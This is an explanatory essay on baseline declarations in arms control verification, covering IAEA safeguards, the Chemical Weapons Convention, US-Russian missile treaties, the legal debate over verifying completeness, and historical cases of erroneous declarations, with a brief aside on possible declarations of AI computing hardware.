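# Initial Declarations and Their Correction in Arms Control Verification

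## What an initial declaration is and what depends on it

Arms control agreements limit, reduce or ban weapons and the materials that go into them. They usually begin with an initial declaration, also called a baseline declaration. Each party lists what it holds and where, and gives the list to the other parties or to an international body. Inspectors use the list during their visits, and years later the parties judge each other's reductions against it. The declaration is one part of verification, the process of gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties comply.

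The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials*, published in July 2014 by a working group of nearly 20 technical and policy experts, defines a baseline declaration as "an initial statement of the number or quantity of accountable items or materials", against which others can compare later information and measure progress. "Accountable" limits the declaration to what the agreement covers, and the US-Russian treaties have mostly counted missiles, launchers and bombers, largely leaving out individual warheads. Warheads are discrete items, while plutonium and highly enriched uranium are quantities that have to be measured. A baseline can range from three national totals (warheads, highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium) to a detailed account by type and use. The group thought states might start with less detail and add more later, as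 others asked for more assurance that the figures were correct and, as a separate matter, complete.

Governments also issue updates, notifications and voluntary statements, and treaties use these names loosely. No universally agreed definitions exist, according to UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook that the UN's disarmament research institute wrote with the London group VERTIC. Some distinctions are still worth keeping:

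- A routine update reports the same categories again at a fixed interval, often yearly, and shows what has changed since the baseline.
- A notification reports a single event, such as a troop movement or a coming military exercise.
- A voluntary transparency statement stands outside any agreement, and nobody has a right to check it. The United States made one in 2010, when it put its stockpile at 5,113 nuclear weapons.

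The Nuclear Threat Initiative sees some value in voluntary figures because a series of them helps outsiders judge whether the numbers stay consistent over time, but it ranks them well below formal declarations that come with provisions for verification.

### Why the first number matters

Suppose a treaty requires a state to halve its missile stock, and the state holds 1,200 missiles but declares only 1,000. It destroys 500 in front of inspectors. Its records then show 500 missiles, and the inspectors find exactly 500 at the declared sites. The records are consistent and the inspections go well, but the state still has 700 missiles, more than the other side agreed to.

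Deeper cuts make this worse, because nobody counts the 200 undeclared missiles and their number stays the same. They equal 20 per cent of the declared stock at the start and 40 per cent after the halving. If a later treaty reduces the declared stock to 100, undeclared missiles will outnumber declared ones two to one. As arsenals shrink, an omission that hardly mattered at first can therefore come to decide the balance between them.

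A state can also gain by overstating its stock. If it holds 1,000 missiles and declares 1,200, it can "halve" its stock to 600 by destroying only 400. The harm a wrong baseline does depends on the kind of obligation. Under a percentage cut, an error in the baseline changes the number of missiles the state may keep. Under a fixed ceiling, a state gains nothing in the end by inflating its baseline, though it can still gain by hiding missiles. Under a complete ban, the declaration is in effect a list of things to destroy, and any item found that isn't on it is a violation, with no further counting needed. UNIDIR reports that this advantage encouraged American and Soviet negotiators to ban intermediate-range missiles outright instead of allowing each side a few.

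Motive makes no difference to the arithmetic. A clerk's mistake and a secret depot can both leave 200 missiles off the list.

### The regimes behind the record

Most of what anyone knows about initial declarations comes from five regimes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material in peaceful use stays in peaceful use. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all such material. A state must send the agency an initial report of its material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement enters into force, and the agency's inspectors check it. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. A few of them have never had to submit an initial report, because states with little or no nuclear material can sign a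 small quantities protocol, and the original version suspends this requirement along with most inspection rights. For 2024, the IAEA drew safeguards conclusions for 175 of 190 states; the other 15 all had the original protocol.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires their destruction. Within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it, each party must send the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) a declaration of its weapons, its production facilities and its plan for destroying them. OPCW inspectors then visit the declared stocks. Many of the relevant chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so parties also declare parts of their civilian chemical industry, which the OPCW checks more or less closely depending on the chemical.

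The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, declared missiles to each other. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. START I (1991) and New START (2010) limited long-range missiles, bombers and the warheads attributed to them. The first figures for the INF Treaty and START I were part of the documents the two sides signed, and each side updated its figures within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force. Each side sent its own inspectors to check the other's figures. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, and Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending its part in New START (Congressional Research Service, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, 2025). By April 2026 the last treaty between the two had expired with no successor, according to *Negotiating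 Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026).

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, limited tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each party told all the others what it held and where, first at signature, again 30 days after entry into force, and then every year. The parties inspected one another, and the treaty set aside the first 120 days after entry into force for checking the initial data.

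Iraq's case differs from the other four because Iraq did not negotiate its obligations. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq had 15 days to give the UN Secretary-General a declaration of what it held, and to declare its nuclear items to the IAEA as well. The IAEA checked the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked the rest. UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM in 1999.

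### From declaration to acceptance

The usual sequence has six steps: declaration, baseline inspection, queries, amendment, acceptance and updates. No regime follows it exactly.

A declaration starts with the records of bases, factories and laboratories. Under IAEA safeguards, a national accounting system measures the nuclear material that sites receive, produce, ship and lose, and compiles a report for the agency, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative explains in its safeguards tutorial. According to an IAEA practice guide (2016), these declarations are the basis for the agency's verification work, and their quality and timeliness significantly affect how efficiently the agency can do it.

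Inspectors then carry out baseline inspections, visiting declared sites early on to compare what they find with what the party declared. Some agreements skip this step. According to UNIDIR, some treaties have each party accept the others' baseline figures automatically, while others allow negotiation over the figures or immediate inspections. Automatic acceptance is quick and avoids an early dispute, but any error in the initial declaration becomes part of the official baseline.

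When someone does check a declaration, they find discrepancies, and inspectors or other parties ask the declaring party about them. The declaring party may explain a discrepancy, for example by saying that the missing item was in transit or that two offices used different cut-off dates. It may also formally amend the declaration. The declaration is accepted when the verifier is willing to base later work on its figures. The verifier may issue an explicit finding or simply stop asking questions, and new evidence can reopen the matter years later.

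Later updates report changes from the baseline. UNIDIR gives the example of a treaty with a baseline of 35,000 troops and a cut of 10 per cent a year for five years. The first update should show 31,500 troops, and any other number would need explaining. This comparison tests progress from the baseline but cannot test whether there were 35,000 troops to begin with.

### Inspections and national technical means

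Inspections differ mainly in how much warning the host gets and in whether they imply an accusation. Routine inspections follow a schedule known to the host in advance. Short-notice inspections give the host less time to hide anything, but they are a normal part of the process and imply no accusation. A few randomly selected inspections can deter cheating about as well as a larger number of predictable ones.

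Challenge inspections are contentious because requesting one implies that another party may have broken the agreement. Multilateral treaties usually let a governing body vote on the request. The inspection goes ahead unless the body votes to stop it under a "red light" rule, or only if the body votes in favour under a "green light" rule. UNIDIR noted in 2003 that challenge inspections had been rare and that parties had not abused them.

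The IAEA uses the term "ad hoc inspections" for those that check a state's initial report and any changes since then, so these serve as baseline inspections. Routine inspections check later declarations. A special inspection goes beyond routine access, and the agency can request one when it considers the information from the state insufficient.

Some treaties keep inspectors on site permanently. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Such continuous monitoring can detect new production after a baseline is declared, but it does little to show whether the baseline was right.

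National technical means are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites, aircraft, radars, seismic stations and listening posts. The phrase is also a euphemism for intelligence in general, and negotiators have tended to avoid defining it. The two US-Soviet agreements of 1972, on missile defences and on long-range missile launchers, relied on these means alone. Later treaties added inspectors and made satellite monitoring easier. Under START I, for example, a party had to open the roofs of its missile silos on request so the other side could count the missiles from space.

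National technical means give a state an independent way to check a baseline declaration. A state that has photographed another's missile bases for years can compare the declaration with its own estimate. The method works best on large objects. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that warheads and small quantities of nuclear material are much harder to find than long-range missiles, bombers or submarines. A few rich states own most of the tools, and an international inspectorate that relies on those states' intelligence risks its reputation for impartiality. UNSCOM faced that problem in Iraq, where it used American satellite photographs and a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft lent by the United States.

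### Who does the checking

Researchers at Uppsala University have tried to put numbers on this history. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms control agreements since 1817, which the centre first released in June 2024 and extended a year later. One of its datasets covers 99 verification mechanisms, meaning separate treaty provisions for checking compliance, in 31 agreements between 1959 and 2015. (Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties for the same 99 mechanisms.)

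The dataset distinguishes checks of initial data from checks of updates, challenges and completed reductions. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, charts all four by type of inspector but states a total only for challenge verification. International bodies carry out 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms, although they run only 21 per cent of mechanisms overall. The paper therefore gives no overall rate for how often treaties have initial data checked.

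In agreements between two states, the parties inspect each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements among many states, the parties inspect each other under 53 per cent of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty does the checking under 26 per cent, and an existing outside organisation does it under the remaining 21 per cent. The five regimes fit this pattern. Americans and Russians checked each other's missile declarations, while the IAEA and the OPCW check declarations from most of the world. CFE had many parties, but they still inspected one another.

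These counts cover provisions on paper, so a clause nobody ever invoked counts as much as one inspectors used every month. The same caution applies to *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), which scores the agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. START I scores highest, at 58.69, followed by New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74). The score combines six features, including the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections start automatically, using weights the team chose. None of the six measures whether the declared data were accurate.

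### Terms for AI hardware

Some researchers propose similar declarations for AI hardware, though so far no international agreement requires them. An AI chip is a processor built for the huge numbers of parallel calculations that training and running AI models require. A cluster is a group of AI chips with fast connections that let them work together on one task. A data centre houses one or more clusters and supplies them with power and cooling. Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which came out in 2022. A chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. Declared compute means the chips, and the data centres holding them, that a state or company has reported to a verifier.

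## Correct and complete are two different claims

A state that submits a baseline declaration claims that it is both correct and complete. The declaration is correct if every item listed exists in the place and quantity given, and complete if nothing that should have been listed is missing. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, recalls the choice of these two words in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations with former inspectors. She and her colleagues settled on them in the office of Hans Blix, then the agency's director general. They debated whether correctness implied completeness, and decided it meant only that if a state said it had something, it did.

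Either claim can hold without the other. The state that holds 1,200 missiles and declares 1,000 has made a correct but incomplete declaration if all 1,000 are where the list puts them. If a state holds 1,000 missiles and declares those plus 200 that don't exist, its list is complete but incorrect. The distinction applies only to itemised lists, because a national total on its own is simply right or wrong.

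Completeness also depends on what the agreement asks for. John Carlson, who ran Australia's safeguards office for 21 years, makes this point about a possible deal with Pyongyang in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* (2020). Something a state has kept to itself is "undeclared" only if an agreement required the state to declare it. If a deal covered only the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, North Korea could leave out its warheads and its declaration would still be complete.

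### Testing correctness by sampling

Inspectors can seldom measure every declared item, so they check a random sample. Suppose a state declares N items and d of them are false: empty, say, or filled with something else. If inspectors pick n items at random, any one false item escapes them with probability 1 − n/N. All d of them escape with a probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing every false item, and solving for n gives

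n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) gives this as the basic sampling formula. For 1,000 declared containers, 50 of them false, and an accepted risk of 5 per cent, β^(1/d) is 0.05^(1/50), or about 0.942, and n is about 58. Inspectors who open 58 of the 1,000 containers therefore have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. The formula assumes that each false container's chance of being missed is independent of the others', which isn't quite true when inspectors never open the same container twice. An exact calculation gives 57, so the formula slightly overestimates the number of containers they need to open.

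Inspectors don't know d in advance, so the IAEA calculates it by dividing the amount of material it wants to be able to detect by the average content of an item. If each container holds 160 grams of plutonium, a state would have to empty 50 of them to collect 8 kg, so d = 50. That is one significant quantity, the approximate amount needed for a bomb. If each container holds 1.6 kg, emptying five is enough, and the sample rises to 451. If a single container holds the full 8 kg, inspectors have to open 950 of the 1,000. The size of the stock matters much less than the share of it that is false. With 10,000 containers and 500 false ones, a sample of 60 is enough.

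All this assumes that inspectors recognise a false item when they open it. A state might take a little from many containers instead of emptying a few, and a quick radiation check that would expose an empty container could easily miss one that is a tenth short. The IAEA therefore divides the sample among several measuring methods, some for detecting missing items and others for detecting small shortfalls. If a method detects a false item only half the time, inspectors have to double the sample from 58 to 116. They must also choose the items at random, which is harder in a storage yard than on paper. One inspector recalls in the PNNL conversations that in South Africa they had to choose from thousands of waste drums on a hill full of cobras and pythons.

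A clean sample means that if 50 or more containers had been false, the inspectors would very probably have opened at least one of them. It doesn't make it 95 per cent certain that the declaration is correct. If only five containers had been false, the same sample would have missed them all about three times in four.

### Why no sample finds a hidden site

Inspectors draw their sample from the declared list, so they can't select an item that isn't on it, whether they open 58 containers or all 1,000. Two states could have identical declarations and identical declared stores, while one also has an undeclared store inside a mountain. Opening every declared container would give the same result in both states, so inspectors couldn't tell from it which one had the extra store.

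Declared sites can hold clues to undeclared ones. Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cloths, and a laboratory analyses the particles, which can show that material the owner never declared was once handled in a building. Sampling more declared containers can't replace this search for evidence that doesn't fit the declared history.

A declaration is complete if it leaves out no material or site that the state should have declared. Finding one hidden store would disprove completeness, but no number of visits can prove it. The IAEA's director general acknowledges this limit in the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), promising "credible assurance" and saying that absolute assurance is not possible.

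A search that finds nothing should reduce suspicion of a hidden plant, and the reduction should be larger if the search was more likely to find one. Suppose an analyst starts with a one-in-ten suspicion that a state has a hidden plant. If a search that would find such a plant 80 per cent of the time finds nothing, the suspicion should fall to about 2 per cent. If the search would succeed only 20 per cent of the time, the suspicion should fall only to about 8 per cent. Inspectors can calculate the chance of success for a sample of containers, but they can only estimate it for a whole country, and much of the disagreement over completeness comes from this.

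The evidence is mostly indirect. Analysts ask whether the declared programme makes sense as a whole, for instance whether the uranium a state mines and imports matches what its plants use. They compare the state's reports with inspection results, satellite images, scientific papers and trade records. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, describes this work in UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020). He adds that finding activity at clandestine plants usually requires intelligence capabilities, which the agency does not have.

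The agency therefore depends partly on what governments choose to tell it about each other. At an IAEA symposium in October 2014, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), Russia repeated its concern that states could mislead the agency with self-interested information. Blix had admitted this risk to the agency's board in 1991, but thought refusing all outside information would be a worse mistake. But the great majority of the information the IAEA uses still comes from the inspected state's reports and the agency's own checks.

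### From checking lists to assessing whole states

For the first twenty years of safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA hardly tested whether declarations were complete. Rockwood describes this period in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, which the Arms Control Association published in 2014, after she had left the agency. Inspectors worked one facility at a time. They looked for undeclared production inside declared plants, especially research reactors, but not for undeclared material elsewhere in the country.

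The discovery in 1991 of Iraq's secret weapons programme ended this approach. That September the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee its work, asked the agency to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's inventory. In February 1992 the board reaffirmed the agency's right to ensure that all nuclear material in peaceful activities is under safeguards. The same year it gave inspectors much earlier warning of new plants by requiring states to send design information as soon as they decided to build, rather than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In February 1993, when inspectors doubted North Korea's first declaration, the board called it essential to "assess the completeness" of that declaration.

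At the end of 1993 the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2, which separated proposals it could carry out under its existing legal authority from those that needed each state's consent. The most important proposal in the first group had analysts evaluate everything known about a state together, instead of judging each facility by itself. The proposals that needed consent became the Additional Protocol, whose model text the board approved in May 1997.

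### What the Additional Protocol adds

The Additional Protocol is a separate agreement that a state may sign on top of its safeguards agreement, and it widens what the state must report. The safeguards agreement mainly covers nuclear material, and its procedures do not apply to uranium in mines. Under the protocol, a state also reports its uranium mines, nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, the manufacture and export of certain equipment, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, and the state must update most of the information every year.

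These reports let analysts check whether a programme is consistent. If a country declares no enrichment plant but has a factory that makes parts for enrichment machines, analysts would ask whether it has an undeclared plant. The reports also make a false statement riskier for the state, because it has to fit with everything else the state has reported.

The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access", meaning visits beyond the routine ones. They can go to any place on a nuclear site, to mines, and to other locations where they need to resolve a question or an inconsistency. They normally give 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a site for an inspection, they can visit another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. During a visit they can look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and examine relevant records.

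Even with the protocol in force, these rights do not open a state's whole territory to a search. The agency is not allowed to check the extra declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and a state can ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets or sensitive designs. Inspectors need the board's approval of the method before they can sample air, water and soil across a wide area.

If a state has both agreements in force and the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared material, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. By the end of 2020 it had done so for 72 countries, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*.

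Heinonen notes that none of the eight states found not fully compliant with their safeguards obligations had a protocol in force at the time. This is weaker evidence for the protocol than it seems, because the cases of Iraq, Romania and North Korea came before the protocol was available in 1997, and a government with something to hide has a reason not to sign one.

### Does the standard agreement already cover completeness?

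Because the protocol is voluntary, it matters what the agency may do without it. The standard agreement, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, follows a model text that IAEA members negotiated in 1970 and 1971. The model's second paragraph gives the agency "the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards will be applied" to "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" of the state, meaning its uranium, thorium and plutonium in peaceful use. The agency reads this as a duty to verify that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct, though some lawyers and governments disagree.

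The agency's case, as Rockwood sets it out, starts from the word "all". Undeclared material is still material in the state, so the agency can't meet its obligation by checking only what the state declared. During the negotiations, South Africa proposed narrower wording, that inspections be "concerned solely with the material reported upon by the state concerned", but the others rejected it.

The agreement gives the agency some means of carrying out this duty. When inspectors check an initial report, they may go wherever the report or their own inspections indicate that nuclear material is present, even if the state did not list the place. The agency can also request a special inspection at other locations.

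The rest of the case comes from the parties' later practice, which under the law of treaties can show what they agreed a text means. Between 1991 and 1993, before anyone had proposed a protocol, the board called for checks of completeness in South Africa and North Korea, whose agreements are the same in substance as everyone else's. Rockwood concludes that the duty comes from the standard agreement itself, and that the protocol only supplies better tools.

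Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), by the international lawyer Daniel Joyner, was the fullest reply and appeared the same month. Joyner points out that where the second paragraph says safeguards apply "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", Rockwood's quotation has an ellipsis. Those terms set out in detail how inspectors check declared material. For undeclared material, he argues, they provide only for special inspections, which require the state's cooperation. On his reading, the agency's tools define its authority. He says it makes no sense that the drafters would grant a broad power and then write procedures for only part of it.

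Joyner also argues that if the second paragraph by itself allowed a search for undeclared material, the agency could choose any site in the country and return as often as it liked, since the agreement sets no limits on such visits. The protocol does set limits, so a state that signed it would be reducing the agency's powers. No government would have agreed to that, he writes.

Early practice supports his view. The IAEA's official history, by David Fischer, describes the 1971 system as "largely one of auditing the State's nuclear material accounts". Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the agency's legal office before becoming director general, later wrote that for decades people expected the agency only to verify what states had declared.

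Joyner denies that the board's decisions carry any weight. A safeguards agreement is a treaty between the agency and a state, and one party's governing body cannot decide what it means for both. He had already examined the board's most-quoted statement in Arms Control Law's *New IAEA DG report on Iran Still Incorrect on the Legal Mandate* (2013). In March 1995 the board accepted its chairman's summary that the safeguards system "should be designed to provide for verification" of both correctness and completeness. Joyner notes that "should be designed" describes a goal, that the summary mentions additional authority which states might grant, and that the board accepted it only as the view of a broad majority.

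Iran has made a similar argument about the board's decisions. Tom Coppen of Utrecht University told Joyner that Iran had raised it in the board in March 2013. Russia began challenging the "state-level concept", the agency's name for planning inspections around each state as a whole, in 2012. Its ambassador, Berdennikov, argued in 2014 that the older system was "by nature resistant to political or other extraneous considerations", because the type and quantity of a state's material and plants determined how much inspection it got. In 2026 Russia still described the newer approach as "merely an experiment" until the board takes a decision on it. Russia's objections are related to Iran's, but they concern how the agency judges states and who approved the method, so a government could hold them and still accept that declarations have to be complete.

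Rockwood's article already answers much of this. She concedes that before 1991 people commonly believed the agency could check only declared material, but she calls the belief ill-founded and attributes the narrow inspections to practice, not law. She considers the protocol useful because it makes access routine, whereas special inspections are exceptional. She points out that the board often decides through a chairman's summary, as it did for one of its findings against Iraq. Some critics would let the agency follow up signs of undeclared material but not look for them. She answers them with Blix's story about a man who searches for his lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there.

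Christopher Ford had defended the agency's reading two years earlier in *“All” materials means all materials* (2012), whose title summarizes his case. In the last round of his debate with Joyner, *IAEA Legal Standards*, Ford denied that he wanted to let inspectors search anywhere by any means. The agreement's procedures support him here. Carlson explains that the agency must first ask the state to agree to a special inspection, and if the state refuses, the matter goes to the board.

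The two sides are closer than their tone suggests, since both accept that a special inspection can pursue undeclared material. The agency has the stronger argument about the duty itself. The negotiators rejected a text that would have stated Joyner's reading of the agreement, and he does not address this in his 2014 reply. His fear of unlimited visits also does not apply to satellite images or published papers, which analysts in Vienna can study without entering the country. He is more persuasive about access. Without a protocol, the agency has few ways to follow a suspicion to an undeclared place, and ElBaradei wrote that special inspections were "arduous to invoke and had almost never been used".

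The agency's annual findings reflect this difference in access. Since its report for 2003, the IAEA has grouped states by type of agreement and by whether they apply an additional protocol, as NTI's *IAEA Safeguards* explains. It looks for undeclared material in every state with a comprehensive agreement, but where no additional protocol is in force, it concludes only that declared material stayed in peaceful use. It draws no conclusion for states that still have the original small quantities protocol. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA's director general said that the limits in that protocol significantly affect the agency's ability to reach a credible conclusion.

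## Why first declarations are wrong

Governments get their first declarations wrong for about six reasons, only one of which is dishonesty. The others are unclear definitions, missing records, clerical and timing errors, stocks the government didn't know it had, and activities that officials thought were too small to report. A single case often involves two or three of these reasons. Inspectors care about the cause because it suggests where else to look. For example, a government that misread a definition has probably misread it at every site, while one that hid a depot may be hiding others.

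### Unclear definitions

In 1997 nine states agreed to publish their stocks of civil plutonium every year: Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their guidelines appear in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998) and are known by its document number, INFCIRC/549. The reports are voluntary and yearly, so they aren't strictly baselines, but they show how nine governments fill in the same form.

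The form lists plutonium by location. Four lines cover unirradiated plutonium inside the country: in stores at reprocessing plants, in fuel factories, in finished fuel, and anywhere else. Three notes below them cover how much of that plutonium belongs to foreigners, the state's own plutonium in other countries, and plutonium in international shipment. A reader can use all seven entries to count the world's stock by location or by owner.

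In the first reports, for 1996, Belgium, Germany, Switzerland and Russia left the note on foreign-owned plutonium blank, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. Japan filled in the note on plutonium abroad, but from 2006 it counted only the fissile isotopes in that plutonium, which most easily sustain a chain reaction, so its foreign and domestic figures were on different bases.

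The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) compiles reports for the end of 2024 that show the effect. Counted by location, the total is about 379 tonnes of plutonium. Counting only what the reporting states own gives about 376 tonnes. The difference of about three tonnes, enough for more than 300 bombs, includes 1.6 tonnes of Italian plutonium stored in Britain, which no owner declares because Italy is not part of the scheme. Conversely, adding Japan's 44.4 tonnes to the British and French totals counts 35.8 tonnes twice, because that much of Japan's plutonium is in Britain and France.

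A declaration can also omit material that fits none of its categories. In March 2011 a Japanese power company loaded fuel containing 640 kg of plutonium into a reactor at its Genkai plant. The Fukushima disaster began that same week, and the reactor never ran with this fuel. Japan's annual plutonium report had a category for unused fuel waiting at power plants but none for unused fuel inside an idle reactor, so the reports for 2011 and 2012 left out the 640 kg, enough for about 80 bombs. Masafumi Takubo, a member of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, spotted the gap, which the panel's *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations* (2014) explains.

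A Japanese official said that fuel in a reactor was exempt from reporting, according to The Japan Times' *Japan failed to report 640 kg of nuclear fuel to IAEA* (2014). The guidelines contradict this, since their entry for finished fuel covers unirradiated fuel "at reactor sites or elsewhere". The definition was clear enough, and the error arose when Japan translated it into its own categories.

An error of this kind recurs in every report until the material moves. Workers unloaded the Genkai fuel in March 2013, and Japan included it in its next report. *Japan's 2013 plutonium report* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2014) puts that year's increase in plutonium inside Japan at 1,538 kg, of which 640 kg had been there all along. Definitional errors also come to light when two states report on the same material and their figures disagree.

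### Records that are missing or scattered

Germany still does not report the plutonium it owns abroad, which outside experts believe is now less than a tonne. The 2010 revision of the Institute for Science and International Security's *Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium (INFCIRC/549)* (2004) attributes this more to a lack of central accounting than to unwillingness. German and Swiss electricity companies had sent spent fuel to foreign reprocessing plants, and neither government appeared to know how much separated plutonium the companies held there, though the companies presumably did.

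In old weapons programmes the records may not exist. In 2000 Britain published a history of the plutonium at Aldermaston, its nuclear weapons research centre. The account, reprinted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists 17.12 tonnes of acquisitions. This includes 0.37 tonnes from "unidentified sites" and 0.29 tonnes of inventory difference, meaning plutonium that the records did not account for. Together they make up about 4 per cent of the total, or some 80 significant quantities. When Britain published its account of highly enriched uranium in 2006, it acknowledged that it had trouble distinguishing material made for civil purposes from material made for military ones.

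The United States introduced its present accounting system for nuclear material in 1965, twenty years after it began enriching uranium on a large scale. To publish a full history of its highly enriched uranium, it had to reconstruct the early decades from surviving records. The reconstruction gave a stock of 619.9 tonnes of uranium-235 in 1996, against 620.3 tonnes in the accounting system. The difference is only 0.4 tonnes, but officials had already written off 3.2 tonnes as inventory differences to reach that result. The American plutonium account has a similar gap.

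When a state loses records by accident, the gap usually covers a whole period or a whole site and includes both innocent and embarrassing material. Poor filing is a less likely explanation if the state has full records for every year except the ones inspectors ask about. It is still possible, because record-keeping is often worst in a programme's first years, which are also the years inspectors most want to know about.

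### Clerical and timing errors

Some mistakes have trivial causes. Belgium entered a dash on its plutonium form for 1996 and a zero in the same place the following year. A zero means there is nothing to report, while a dash could mean the same, or that nobody knew the amount, or that the government preferred not to disclose it. Other mistakes come from mixing up units. The Institute for Science and International Security's table for 2008 gives Russia 300 tonnes of plutonium in finished fuel, although the total for all the countries is only 256 tonnes. The figure must be 300 kg. An error that large is easy to notice, but two transposed digits might go unnoticed for years.

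Timing errors arise because a declaration describes a single day. A container that leaves one site on 30 December and reaches another on 3 January may appear on neither site's list, or on both. The INFCIRC/549 form has a separate note on shipments for this reason. Ownership can also change without a shipment. In April 2013 Japan took ownership of 650 kg of German plutonium stored in Britain. Because Germany doesn't report what it holds abroad, Japan's total rose by 650 kg while no other country's fell.

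Plutonium stocks also shrink with age. About a tenth of civil plutonium is the isotope plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium in roughly 13 years. A store that held 100 tonnes when new would therefore hold about 95 tonnes by then, even if nobody had removed any. The declarations don't make clear whether states correct for this, so two honest states with identical stores could report figures five tonnes apart.

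Rounding adds a smaller uncertainty. States round their figures for unirradiated plutonium to the nearest 100 kg, so a correct entry can be off by up to 50 kg, which is six significant quantities.

A timing error usually has a matching error somewhere else. If one depot's count is a container short, another's is one too high or a transport document accounts for the difference, and the next report corrects the counts. A clerical error can often be traced to one sheet of paper. Even under New START, whose parties had decades of practice, one count needed correcting.

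### Stocks the government did not know about

Albania ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1994, and the convention took effect for it on 29 April 1997. Its first declaration was due within 30 days. In November 2002 Albania told the OPCW that it had discovered a stockpile of chemical weapons, which it formally declared in March 2003. The Arms Control Association's *Albania to Receive Nunn-Lugar Assistance* reports the government's explanation that officials had found the chemicals while searching the country for arms that the former communist regime had hidden.

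Albania's stock came to 16,678 kg, mostly mustard agent and lewisite, which blister the skin and lungs. It lay in about 600 canisters, some with Chinese labels, in a bunker in the hills outside Tirana. The dictator Enver Hoxha had apparently acquired it in the 1970s or 1980s, and according to press reports the army forgot about it after his death in 1985. Albania then went through several changes of government and, in 1997, an armed uprising in which crowds looted military depots, so the defence ministry could plausibly have lost track of one bunker among thousands.

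Arms Control Wonk's *Qafëmollë* (2013) mentions that Matthew Tompkins has questioned the discovery story. On the sceptical view, the government always knew about the weapons and revealed them only when the attacks of September 2001 had made disarmament politically rewarding. CNN had broadcast an item on chemical weapons in Albania in April 1997, the month the convention took effect. A year later the *Washington Post* reported an Albanian prosecutor's statement that former officials had authorised the use of lethal gas. These reports are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Albania Special Weapons*, a page on the GlobalSecurity website, that nothing in the open literature had suggested that Albania had chemical weapons.

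These reports show that somebody in the Albanian state had reason to think about chemical weapons before 2002, but not that the people who prepared the declaration knew of this bunker. A government can also be partly ignorant. A guard may know what is in a building when the minister doesn't, and a minister who suspects something may decide not to ask.

There is much less doubt that governments don't know what they have when the munitions are old. Armies fired nearly 66 million chemical shells in the First World War, and farmers and builders still dig them up. Hart reports in *The Continuing Legacy of Old and Abandoned Chemical Weapons* that the Belgian disposal plant near Ypres receives about 10,000 items a year, of which 5 to 10 per cent turn out to be chemical. Belgium therefore discovers perhaps 500 to 1,000 chemical shells a year that it did not know it had.

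Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that finds old chemical weapons after joining has 180 days to report them. "Old" means made before 1925, or made between 1925 and 1946 and now too decayed to use. A separate category covers weapons that one state abandoned on another's territory. By the end of 2006, states had declared about 117,000 old chemical weapons and 37,600 abandoned ones.

Estimates of what remains in the ground are poor. In 1992 China estimated that Japan had abandoned about two million chemical weapons there, but joint surveys later reduced this to about 350,000. In Japan itself, a 1973 survey identified 18 sites where chemical weapons had probably been present at the end of the war. A survey thirty years later listed 114 known or suspected sites, of which only four had been confirmed.

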